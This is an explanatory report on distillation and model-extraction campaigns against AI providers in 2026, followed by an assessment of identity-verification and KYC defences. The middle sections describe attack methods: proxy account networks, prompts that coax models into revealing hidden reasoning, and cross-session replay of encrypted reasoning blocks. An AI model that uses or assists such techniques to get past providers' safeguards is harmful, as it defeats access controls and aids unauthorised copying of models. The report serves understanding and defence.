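# Identity verification and other defences against AI model extraction

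## What model extraction is and how the known campaigns were run

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model's abilities or parameters by sending it queries, without access to the model's files. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable language models on computers they control and sell access through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. Customers get only the model's answers, but those answers are good material for training a different model. An extractor is anyone who collects them for that purpose without permission. Since early 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese competitors of doing this, and in 2026 they began to publish counts of the accounts and requests involved.

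The obvious countermeasure is to find out who the customers are. Banks have long done this under the name "know your customer" (KYC), which means establishing who a customer is and, in fuller versions, who owns it and what it will use the service for. Identity verification, which matches a person or organisation to official documents, is one part of KYC. Whether KYC can stop extraction by itself or mostly supports other defences depends on how extractors get their accounts and how little model output they need to collect.

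### Copying parameters and copying behaviour

The older research on extraction went after the parameters, the numbers that training sets inside a model. Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how cheaply this works on simple models. Take logistic regression, which turns $d$ input features $x$ into a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. If the API returns $p$ itself, the attacker can undo the squashing function $\sigma$ and get

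$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. So $d+1$ suitable queries give the attacker the entire model.

That method has no known counterpart for a whole large language model, with its billions of parameters and many nonlinear layers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can still recover the last layer, which multiplies an internal vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. The score vectors $z = Wh$ have tens of thousands of entries, but they all lie in a space with only as many dimensions as $h$ has, which is far fewer. With enough score vectors, an attacker can use standard linear algebra to find the size of $h$ and then $W$ itself, up to an unknown invertible transformation. The attack recovered this layer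 from two small OpenAI models for under 20 dollars, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The last layer alone is not enough to run a model.

The campaigns that providers complain about today don't copy a model's parameters. They use distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the training works, the student behaves like the teacher but has different parameters. Companies use different names for unauthorised distillation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) treats "model extraction attack" and "distillation attack" as near synonyms. OpenAI prefers "adversarial distillation", which its post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another.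 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" more narrowly, to cover only covert campaigns on an industrial scale. A university group that secretly trained a model on a few thousand Gemini answers would meet Google's definition but not Anthropic's.

Distillation is ordinary engineering when the model's owner permits it. AI developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that Google Cloud sells distillation as a service. The text of a request does not show whether the owner has given permission, which is a large part of why extraction is hard to defend against.

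### What an extractor collects

Extractors take three kinds of output, and each feeds a somewhat different kind of training.

Plain answers are the simplest: solved problems, working code, complete records of an agent using software tools. The extractor pairs each prompt $x$ with the teacher's answer $y$ and runs supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ so that the student would have been likely to write the same answer, token by token:

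$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Nothing in this formula refers to the teacher's parameters, or even to the probabilities the teacher assigned to its words. Text is enough.

A page of reasoning traces is more useful for training a student model than a page of answers alone. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, and a student trained on it can learn to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer. Providers therefore usually show customers only a shortened version, called a reasoning summary. Much of the effort in the 2026 campaigns went into getting around these summaries.

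Extractors can also use the teacher model to score the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek sent Claude, Anthropic's model, grading tasks with a rubric attached, so that Claude served as the reward signal for another model's training. The student can learn from these scores without seeing any of the teacher's writing. A score carries much less information than a page of reasoning, but it gives the student feedback on its own attempts, which copied answers cannot do. Reinforcement learning also needs many tasks to practise on, and Anthropic reports that extractors had Claude generate tens of thousands of them.

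### The steps of a campaign

A campaign first needs access to the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The usual way around this is a proxy network (also called a "transfer station" in the trade), a reseller's pool of accounts through which other people's requests reach the provider. Anthropic says the operator opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, adds API keys stolen from real companies, and sells the combined access. The reseller forwards each customer's request from one of its accounts, so the provider sees only that account.

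These networks are hard to shut down because they spread traffic over the provider's own API and the cloud platforms that also offer its models, and when the provider bans one account, the operator opens another. Requests from their many ordinary customers also help hide the extraction. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed in among unrelated requests. Extractors also get access in other ways. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, and companies that use aggregators, services that offer many models behind one interface and strip out the details of who is asking. Identity checks target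 access to the models, so they do nothing about an extractor who buys saved conversations from a reseller and never opens an account.

Next the extractor sends prompts, which can look harmless individually. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and back its insights with complete reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might write. The campaign was recognisable because variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. The defences at this step are therefore limits on how much each account may use, and detection. Some detection tools link accounts to each other. Others are classifiers, models that label a request, an answer or an account as suspicious or not. To avoid being detected by repetition, extractors can send real people's questions instead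 of manufactured ones, as several of the campaigns below did.

The lab must then collect and filter the replies, which takes a lot of work. Anthropic watched Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) feed captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them up before training, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days. An unnamed lab tested over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that Chinese companies check the quality of what they receive to detect tampering by the provider. A provider can act at this step by withholding the reasoning trace or by sending anti-distillation output, which is altered so that it still serves a reader but trains a student model less well.

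The extractor trains its model on its own machines, where the provider cannot observe the training. At that stage, the provider has two defences left: watermarking and action by courts and governments. A watermark is a statistical pattern placed in the outputs beforehand so that someone can recognise them later.

### How much data a student needs

Extracting a narrow skill can take surprisingly little data. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 27% to 50%. They picked the questions from a pool of about 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on the full pool added no substantial gain, and 1,000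 questions picked at random gave clearly worse results, so for this purpose the filtering mattered more than the volume.

At the other end of the range, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems, to fine-tune six smaller open models, according to its January 2025 report on R1. This time the teacher was R1, DeepSeek's own model, so the training had the owner's full permission. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 72.6% on the same competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size by large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher, and it got 47%. At this size, copying a strong teacher gave better results than training without one and took less computation, which explains much of the appeal of extraction.

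Evidence from 2026 is vaguer. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve coding, tool use and logical reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested, but it did not say how many. The campaigns with totals in that report ranged from about 400,000 exchanges to 151 million, so the finding gives only a very loose upper bound on the number needed.

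Copying a frontier model would take more than the 1,000 examples used for s1, because the s1 student had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it was given any Gemini traces. The traces most likely improved its results by training it to use abilities it already had. A lab that wants a competent coding agent needs examples across many languages, tools and kinds of failure, and a single long coding task can use up dozens of exchanges, if an exchange means one request and one reply. The extractor also discards much of what it collects. Even so, the published counts suggest that cutting a campaign from ten million exchanges to a hundred thousand could leave the extractor with enough for a narrow skill, provided that the hundred thousand are good ones.

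Anthropic says that in its research a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges had little to do with either, because general reasoning carries over. It says the teacher model's safeguards do not. The company has not published the figures behind these findings. If Anthropic is right, a provider cannot protect its most sensitive capabilities just by refusing questions about them.

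### The campaigns of early 2026

Public accusations go back to early 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and OpenAI accused it of distillation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the US Congress in February 2026.

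On 12 February 2026, Google reported that its Threat Intelligence Group had identified over 100,000 prompts containing an instruction to keep the language of Gemini's "thinking content" strictly consistent with the user's main language. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning, and Google interpreted the instruction as an attempt to expose the full reasoning trace. It inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says that its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. It did not name a culprit, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, which suggests that they do not come only from China.

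Eleven days later Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and named the companies it held responsible. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted coding agents and tool use, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts may have been the most carefully chosen. Besides the grading tasks, they gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it and write that out step by step. This produces a plausible reconstruction rather than the original trace, but a student model can still train on it. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from censored topics.

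The MiniMax campaign is the only one in that disclosure that Anthropic detected before the extractor had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. On this evidence, labs repeat extraction with each release of the teacher model, so a provider that stops it once will have to stop it again.

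### Relayed customers and replayed reasoning

By the summer, the volumes had grown and the methods had changed. In late June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). The September report gave totals for five companies, which the table lists alongside the earlier disclosures and OpenAI's.

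| Accuser and date | Accused | Reported volume | Period | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | nobody named | over 100,000 prompts | not given | Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | not given | coding agents, tool use |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | not given | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
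| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | not given | reasoning, grading |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | reasoning traces, long software tasks |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million exchanges | May to July 2026 | reasoning traces, customers' exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 | reasoning traces, customers' exchanges |
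| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million exchanges | 17 days in June and July 2026 | reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 exchanges | 20 days in March and April 2026 | replayed user sessions |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | people associated with Moonshot, for a core cluster | 16,000 requests | 24 and 25 July 2026 | protected reasoning |

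The totals are misleading on their own because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average more than 860,000 a day, over three times Moonshot's daily average, even though Moonshot's total is nearly double.

Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before the final answer. Alibaba then turned the output into fine-tuning data for its Qwen models. At its peak, the operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. One pool of almost 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies (connections that make traffic appear to come from private homes). When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second one. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

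Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and showed them Claude's replies as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is under 60 requests per account on average, which matters for any scheme of usage limits. The requests were live ones from customers, and Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges, so the 300,000 figure is not a count of stolen training data, though people often quote it as one. The arrangement is still attractive to an extractor because real customers supply varied, realistic prompts and their traffic looks like ordinary use.

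By the same account, DeepSeek selected users who reached its models through coding harnesses (programs that let a model work as a software agent) and relayed some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and later replayed them through Claude to make training data, but did not serve Claude's answers to anyone. Most of this began just as a free trial of Xiaomi's own model was ending. The relayed material included names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people, who did not know that a second company was reading it.

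The most technical of the new methods exploited the way providers handle reasoning across a conversation. A model often needs its earlier reasoning at the next turn. To avoid storing that text, OpenAI encrypts it and sends the customer's software an unreadable block, which the software returns with the next request. Anthropic instead sends a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to look up the reasoning. In both systems, the provider can turn what the customer holds back into text for the model. To get that text without breaking any encryption, an extractor saves the block or signature, sends it in a new conversation and asks the model to write out the reasoning. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack and attributes it to Moonshot and DeepSeek.

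OpenAI faced the same approach in July. Activity started at a low level on 1 July and jumped on the 24th and 25th, when the company logged 16,000 requests with the extraction pattern from over 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Investigators followed related prompts to a wider cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI says it had fully disrupted by 28 July, as The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports. These numbers are tiny next to Anthropic's millions, but 16,000 successful requests would have yielded 16,000 hidden traces, sixteen times as many as in the s1 training set.

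OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, but independent researchers have shown that the method could work. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August 2026, describes their tests in early July on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They passed a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed the attack paths were real, and that the researchers could no longer repeat the attacks after the providers responded.

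The September report names two more companies but gives no total for either. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that log their users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy network behind a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose is to collect the conversations.

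### Who vouches for the numbers

Apart from the researchers' test of the replay method, the evidence comes from the accusers. They hold the logs, so outsiders cannot recount the requests or check how analysts distinguished a campaign from heavy ordinary use. The accusers also compete with the accused and have policies to promote. Anthropic argued in its February post that the campaigns reinforce the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported.

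The evidence for attribution varies in strength. In February Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors. For DeepSeek, it traced accounts to specific researchers and found that the accounts shared payment methods and had synchronised timing. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans. These claims are specific enough that errors would embarrass Anthropic, but it did not publish the underlying records. Its September report has even more detail about the labs' internal work, including which versions of Qwen the data helped to train. A likely reason is that the labs also used Claude for the engineering. SenseTime, for example, described its plans to Anthropic's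 model when it had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor the training runs.

OpenAI is more cautious in its attribution. It links a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot but leaves open whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

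The American government has gone further than the companies. In April 2026 a White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation, though Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and asserted that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because a lab can extract data on a huge scale and still owe most of its progress to its own work. Request logs show what a lab took, but measuring how much its model gained would require training the model again without the extracted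 data, which only the accused labs could do.

The advisory also gives dates that cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had been out since January. The agencies may mean the revised versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the dates would still be wrong.

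The accused side has responded in much less detail. China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from his company. Moonshot's denial came before the September disclosures and concerns only K3, so it does not address the charge that the company relayed its customers' requests to Claude. The NSA, CISA and FBI contradict the denial, saying that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a newer and stronger model than the Opus line, to train K3. Anthropic's September case study does not settle the matter, because it names only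 Opus models in connection with Moonshot and describes Zhipu as the lab that targeted Fable.

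## How a provider checks who its customers are

The investigators behind these disclosures had to work out who controlled each account after the model had already answered its requests. KYC is meant to establish this before the customer gets access.

Banks' customer checks have four parts. The bank collects the customer's name, address, date of birth and official identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. If the customer is a company, the bank also asks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even if they do so through other companies. It rates the customer's risk, so that a money-transfer firm with clients abroad gets more scrutiny than a teacher opening a current account. It then monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions to the government.

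AI companies identify some of their customers in this way. They also rate risk roughly, asking for more before they give access to riskier capabilities, and monitor use, largely with automated classifiers. They have adopted checks on ownership the least. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions owners in its published list of what a business should have ready.

### From an email address to a declared purpose

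The lightest check is a code sent to an email address or a phone, which takes an honest customer about a minute. A correct reply proves that someone could read messages there at that moment, but not who that person is. Disposable email addresses were enough for one of Alibaba's account pools. Phone numbers are harder to get in bulk, but people rent them out.

A payment card proves that its issuer will approve a charge. The issuing bank has usually verified the cardholder, but it does not share its records with the AI company, and the card number may be stolen or belong to a virtual card. Requiring a card also takes away some of the customer's anonymity and excludes anyone without a card that works internationally.

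A government document with a live selfie is the first check that ties an account to a particular person. The customer photographs the document and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces and looks for signs that the camera is pointing at a live person. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original, unexpired physical document with a full name, a date of birth and a clear portrait. OpenAI refuses photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital driving licences, presumably because image files are easy to forge and share. The check does not establish who employs the person, who will use the account later or where the answers will go, so an engineer at an AI lab and a student paid to show a passport would both pass. A leak would also do customers much more harm than at the earlier levels, because they can't change their face as easily as a password.

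OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts can lead to a block. This limit probably matters more against extraction than the face match. It was looser when the scheme began in April 2025, when one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*), so one willing document holder could have verified about four a year. Extraction campaigns need hundreds or thousands of accounts, so a rule that makes verified people scarce raises their costs in a way that checking a single face once does not.

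Providers can also check an organisation's records. OpenAI asks for the legal name exactly as it appears in official records, an address, a tax or registration number if requested, and accurate information about the organisation's activities or intended use. It may also ask for proof that the applicant has authority to act for the organisation. It can compare all this with business registers and tax records, and it may run "compliance or risk screening", which it does not explain. Together these checks prove that a legal entity exists and that the applicant has some connection with it, but they don't necessarily show who owns it. This gap is especially serious for Anthropic, because its ban on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries depends on ownership, and a shell company of the kind it says MiniMax used also has a registration number. A large firm can supply the paperwork easily, but a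 developer working alone may find it difficult to produce.

At the top, the customer declares what it will use the model for and accepts terms that hold it to the declaration. The clearest example is OpenAI's vetted access for cybersecurity work. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for one such programme, asks for additional identification and details of professional use, and requires applicants to be willing to answer more questions before and after they get access. A dishonest applicant will write whatever an honest one would, so a declaration proves almost nothing when it is made. It becomes useful later, when the provider can compare it with what the customer does and has grounds to close the account if the two differ. OpenAI concedes on the form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. Applicants may also have to disclose projects or clients they would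 rather keep private.

### What the providers ask for in practice

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents through Persona, a verification company. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot with such a check. According to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic accepts an original passport, driving licence, state or provincial ID card, or national identity card from most countries. It refuses student cards, employee badges, bank cards, temporary paper IDs, and any copy or digital version. Users may also have to take a live selfie. By late August Anthropic had extended the scheme to organisations, which must supply a legal name, an address and a registration number along with the photo ID of the person applying.

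The triggers for verification are vague. Users may see a prompt when they reach "certain capabilities", during "routine platform integrity checks", or under other safety and compliance measures. Verified users can still lose their accounts, and Anthropic listed the grounds in an earlier version of the page: repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, use by someone under 18, and account creation from an unsupported location. The location rule is the most relevant to Chinese labs, but a passport is weak evidence of location because it shows a person's citizenship, not where they are.

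Anthropic broadened the legal basis for its identity checks on 8 July, when a revised privacy policy took effect. The policy applies only to the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), according to PPC Land. It adds a category of data that includes the identity document, selfie photos or video, and facial geometry templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face used for matching. After an outcry, Anthropic said the change concerned only a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and that the check gave them a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reports that in April a spokesperson had instead referred to a "small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse.

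These statements are narrower than the documents they explain. The Miami Herald noted this about the wording on routine integrity checks, and a prompt that appears when a user reaches a certain capability is hard to describe as an appeal. There is also no figure for "small". ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed which features trigger the check, how long Persona keeps the data or what share of users will be checked.

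OpenAI requires verification for certain products, features and models on its API. Customers who fail keep the access they already had. OpenAI vets customers separately for cyber access. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) added tiers in April. Customers in the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software for weaknesses without the source code.

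Help Net Security reported in April 2026 that Google's Gemini chatbot had no comparable requirement. Some cloud platforms resell several companies' models, and customers there sign up with the platform, so a selfie check on the developer's own website does not cover their accounts. OpenAI said in its April post that it may have less direct visibility into the user, environment or purpose of a request that arrives through a third party. For that reason, it may restrict its more permissive cyber models on such platforms and for customers whose contracts prevent it from retaining their data.

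These schemes serve different ends, and most of them were not built with distillation in mind.

| Check | Who meets it | What it is for | Bearing on extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's identity and business check | users and organisations that Anthropic prompts | abuse, policy enforcement, legal duties | indirect: covers fraudulent accounts and unsupported locations |
| OpenAI's organisation verification | customers who want certain models or features | safe use of advanced models | indirect: limits each person to one account or organisation |
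| OpenAI's vetted cyber access | security professionals and their employers | cyber misuse | slight: guards special models and permissions |
| Age checks on ChatGPT, also by Persona | users whose age is in question | protecting minors | none: an adult extractor passes |

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's verification page mentions distillation. Extraction would count as "abuse" under Anthropic's policies, and a check against payment fraud will stop some extractors because they use stolen cards. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the analyst firm Forrester, covers the 2025 launch and suggests reasons more relevant to extraction. Forrester expected OpenAI's reasons to include blocking developers based in rogue countries and tying each developer to a single client organisation.

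### Faces, documents and wrongful refusals

The main privacy objection concerns who holds the data. Anthropic says that Persona collects and keeps the images, and that Anthropic views them only through Persona's platform and only when it needs to, such as to review an appeal. It also says that nobody trains models on them. This arrangement keeps passports off Anthropic's servers, but Persona does the same work for other large services, and holding all those documents makes it a more attractive target. Anthropic also tells users that it uses the data only to confirm who they are, but its contract lets its partners use the data for fraud prevention too.

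Persona's history made users more suspicious. Biometric Update reports that the chat service Discord tested Persona's age checks in February 2026 and dropped them after a backlash. Users objected that Peter Thiel, co-founder of the surveillance-software company Palantir, had invested in Persona, and security researchers found Persona's interface code exposed on a server authorised for US government use. Persona fixed the exposure and denied working with federal agencies. None of this shows that Persona misused anyone's documents, but users can't inspect the arrangement, and without a published retention period they can't know how long the risk lasts. Illinois law also protects face templates as biometric information.

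Both companies reject people who have no photo ID, or whose only current ID is digital or a temporary paper licence. Other people have the right document and fail anyway. In the OpenAI forum thread *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer described how the system reported success but the settings page then showed a rejection, and they could not use GPT-5 through the API. In another thread, *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an applicant got stuck because the software had misjudged the language of a document, and learned that support staff could not reset the attempt. In a third, *Organization Verification Policy*, a user asked whether Russians may use their national IDs. A forum member found the Russian internal passport among the document types in the vendor's database, but OpenAI does not offer its API in Russia, and the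 best advice anyone could give was to try it.

Forum complaints show how little an honest customer can do after a verification error, but not how often such errors happen, because people who pass without trouble don't post. OpenAI now says some applicants may get a retry or an appeal, but nobody can manually override a result or give further details about a decision. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a help form.

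Customers can also leave. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expected some to move to providers without such checks or to run open models on their own machines. This may be the most persuasive objection for a company considering a stricter policy, because it would lose revenue from the honest customers who leave.

### The argument from the Bank Secrecy Act

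The fullest case against KYC for AI comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Cato argues against government mandates, using cybersecurity as its example, but much of its reasoning also applies to voluntary checks. It says KYC is justified only if several premises all hold: some class of transactions carries heightened risk; no adequate alternative exists; knowing more about the customer makes timely detection possible; the company can pick out the risky transactions precisely, without collecting more information than it needs or misusing it; detection leads to enforcement; and enforcement serves the public. Cato thinks nearly all of these premises fail.

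Cato's best example is a pair of users who type the same prompt, asking a model to map a network's exposed services. One is testing the defences of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The lab can't tell them apart from the text, and if it asks, the honest user will answer fully and the criminal will lie. On Cato's view, KYC therefore gets accurate information only from honest users. OpenAI's February post starts from the same observation, using a request to find vulnerabilities in code, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that because the request is ambiguous, the provider needs to know about the person. The disagreement depends on whether the provider can verify what customers tell it. It can check an employer or a company registration against outside records, but it can't check a customer's intention, which is what matters with distillation.

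Cato also argues that stored descriptions of customers' cyber work would show a thief who is probing which systems. It adds that researchers, academics and journalists who think the government may read their questions will stop asking how exploits work, or will ask foreign and open models instead. Cato does not measure this chilling effect, but the concern is plausible, and it is strongest for schemes that link a real name to a record of every question.

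Cato cites the Bank Secrecy Act as evidence that KYC fails in practice. This 1970 US law requires banks to keep records and to report cash transactions above $10,000 and suspicious activity. Cato says that in a single year the system cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports and led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Some of these figures are better supported than others. All three come from Nicholas Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, and he presented them to a House subcommittee in May.

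The count of reports is sound. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them, lists categories totalling about 28.7 million in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three quarters are routine reports of large cash transactions. Another 1.8 million are declarations of foreign accounts, which the account holders file themselves, so not all of the reports are from banks about their customers.

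The 275 is Anthony's own estimate and contains a slip. FinCEN published only a percentage: 11.7% of the investigations that the IRS's criminal branch opened that year originated from a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony had no count of investigations for 2025, so he assumed 2,631 from the average of earlier years. On that assumption the reports started

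$$2{,}631 \times 0.117 \approx 308$$

investigations. Multiplying again by 0.893 gives 275, which is the number that began with suspicious activity reports alone. The correction hardly changes the picture.

The cost figure, 59 billion dollars, is the weakest. It comes from Forrester's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), commissioned by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada and multiplied the average spending they reported by the number of financial institutions. But 62% of the respondents worked at institutions with at least 10 billion dollars in assets. If the multiplier includes the thousands of small banks and credit unions, the total is too high, perhaps by a lot. The Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that compliance costs at 11 banks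 ranged from about 14,000 dollars to about 21 million dollars a year. Anthony argues in his testimony, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), that the figure is instead too low, because it leaves out the harm to customers whom banks drop for being expensive to check.

Counting only investigations that a report started also understates how useful the reports are. The IRS (2026) says it searched the filings in 94% of its criminal cases and that almost 89% of investigations had at least one filing on the main subject. FinCEN says the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some tie to the reports. But a search may find nothing useful, and a person who handles a lot of cash will have filings whether or not they help anyone. GAO's survey of six agencies is better evidence. It found that more than 72% of their investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used the reports, and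 that users most often found them relevant for identifying new suspects or expanding existing cases. Anthony replies that investigators could use a warrant to get information that helps once a case is open. That is a reasonable position on financial privacy, but it implies that the information is useful.

Even perfect Bank Secrecy Act figures would be only a loose guide to model extraction, because they measure how often a report to the government starts a criminal case. An AI company that discovers a false identity can close the account the same day without an investigator's help, and nobody has published how many extractions such checks stop. Cato's remark about structuring, the practice of splitting a large deposit into sums below the reporting threshold, is the part of the banking analogy that applies best. Cato expects AI users to do the equivalent by spreading work across accounts and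 providers, as the proxy networks already do.

Cato's alternatives apply less well to model extraction. It would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and improved security practice. But it also says that American subpoenas carry little weight in some foreign jurisdictions, and most of the accused labs are in those jurisdictions.

### Checking only the access that needs it

The usual reply to the privacy and exclusion objections is to check fewer people. Forrester's analysts compare AI with banking and healthcare, which have long required strong proof of identity for high-risk, high-value transactions. They note that a request to summarise a sports team's strategy needs no more proof than a web search. OpenAI takes this approach with its vetted cyber access. Security researchers who identify themselves meet fewer refusals, so verification may make their work easier rather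 than discourage it, at least for those willing to give their names. Even Cato calls KYC a sensible choice when a lab gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems.

Cato and the AI companies are therefore closer than their rhetoric suggests, though they still dispute how far beyond that small set the checks should reach. The cyber programmes can be selective because the dangerous capability is narrow and few people need it. The extraction campaigns of 2026 mainly targeted coding, tool use and general reasoning, which ordinary customers also pay for, so a provider can't identify risky requests by their subject. It could instead require checks for its newest models, as OpenAI does with organisation verification for some of its own, or for customers who buy in volume. Checks on new models would at least cover a likely target, given how quickly MiniMax turned to a new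 Claude release. But every honest developer who wanted the same model would also face them, including those whose documents the software misreads.

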